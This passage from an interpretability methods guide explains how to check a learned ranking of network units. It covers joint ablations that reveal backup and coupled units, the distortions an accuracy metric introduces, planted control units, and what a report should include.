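Suppose removing any of the other 13 pairs reduces performance by about the sum of the reductions from removing each unit alone. Units 3 and 4 are then backups for each other, since the network still performs well without either one but not without both. Units 5 and 6 work as a pair, because removing either one loses nearly everything they do together.

These losses also explain the fitted rates. Unit 4 is present in 82% of masks, so keeping unit 3 lowers the loss by 0.01 in those and 0.30 in the rest, an average of 0.062. Keeping unit 4 doesn't lower the loss when unit 3 is present but lowers it by 0.29 when unit 3 is absent, an average of 0.046. Unit 3's average is just above the penalty of 0.05 and unit 4's is just below it, so a longer fit would have kept unit 3 and dropped unit 4. Keeping both units 5 and 6 adds two penalties, or 0.10, and lowers the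 loss by only 0.09, so the fit drops them at λ = 0.05, but they would be worth keeping at any λ below 0.045.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reads the sign differently, treating a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects as redundancy and a larger one as coupling. In the medical model AlphaMed-8B, removing a set of heads and a set of neurons together had an effect 1.8 smaller than the 7.6 expected from adding their separate effects. Exact copies can't produce this pattern, because removing only one of them has no effect. The heads may instead pass information to the neurons, so that removing either set breaks the same route.

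The same work warns against dividing the difference by the expected sum. For units 3 and 4 this gives a ratio of 29, but if unit 3's individual effect had been 0.02 instead of 0.01, the ratio would have been 14.

A positive difference doesn't prove there is a backup either. Removing the head described earlier worsens performance by 0.3, removing its counterweight improves it by 0.7, and removing both worsens it by 0.3. The joint harm is 0.7 above the sum of the separate harms. The improvement from removing the counterweight alone identifies it as a counterweight. Removing a backup pair should also do much more harm than removing either member alone.

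Accuracy is a poor measure for this test because it has a floor. Suppose a two-way classifier is 90% accurate and can't fall below 50%. If removing either of two unrelated units lowers accuracy by 30 points, removing both can lower it by at most 40, so the units will look like partners. Accuracy can also exaggerate backups, because it changes only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. Chen and colleagues' three connections may be an example. Removing any one from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but removing any two lowered it from 100% to about 31%. Measuring the gap between the two names' scores would show whether the damage really grows so suddenly.

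If no pair of units explains a disagreement, the next step is to remove larger groups, or to remove a unit known to matter and measure the others again.

### 6. Plant a feature whose role is known

The earlier steps compare methods with each other, so they could miss a mistake that all the methods share. A planted feature gives us a known answer to check the methods against, as Maeda's 100 informative inputs did.

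The simplest test unit to plant is an idle one. We add a seventh unit with the same activation as unit 1 and outgoing weights of zero, so the network's output doesn't change. A finished fit should drop this unit. If it gets a low drop rate instead, the drop rates reflect activity, and we should go back to step 2. If its keep probability ends near 0.10, like that of unit 6, then that value alone can't distinguish a useful unit from a useless one.

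We can also replace unit 2 with two units that each have half its outgoing weights. The output again stays the same, and removing both halves must raise the loss by 0.22. If λ is higher than the increase in loss that each half prevents, the fit may drop both, which shows how finely a function can be split across units before the fit drops it.

Planting a real backup or combination usually means training a small network for the purpose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small language models to copy a symbol from the prompt under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. The study first removed components directly and confirmed that the two rules used different components in six models. Its search method then found the difference too, which makes the method's failure to find separate mechanisms for common and rare words more convincing.

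The direct check matters because a network may not use a planted feature as intended, as the supposedly useless inputs in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data suggest. If direct removal shows that the network uses a feature the ranking missed, a researcher should change the starting point, the penalty or the grouping and test again before trusting the other rates.

### 7. Report the disagreements with the ranking

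After these steps, the reading of the six units changes considerably.

| Part of the network | Cost of removing it | Revised reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.40 | The network relies on it |
| Units 3 and 4 | 0.30 | The network needs at least one of them |
| Unit 2 | 0.22 | The network relies on it |
| Units 5 and 6 | 0.09 | The network uses them together, for a smaller effect |

The original ranking put unit 2 above units 3 and 4, but units 3 and 4 together matter more than unit 2. It also made unit 6 look dispensable, although removing it alone raises the loss by 0.08. The report should include the original rates, the increases in loss from removing units separately and jointly, the correlation of 0.54, and the results for every penalty, seed and starting point. It should also state what replaced the removed units, which loss function was used and which data, since changing any of these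 could change the ranking.

The report fails if it names one set of units as the mechanism when other sets passed the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often several sets pass by examining every possible part of some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three units and output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 different parts of it that could do the whole task alone. None of the many such networks they examined had exactly one valid explanation of this kind. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations. They also found 3,209 working parts in the last few layers of a larger digit classifier.

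They point out that having several explanations may not matter if we only want to predict or control what the network does. Someone building a smaller network could keep either unit 3 or unit 4, but someone who wants to disable the function has to remove both.
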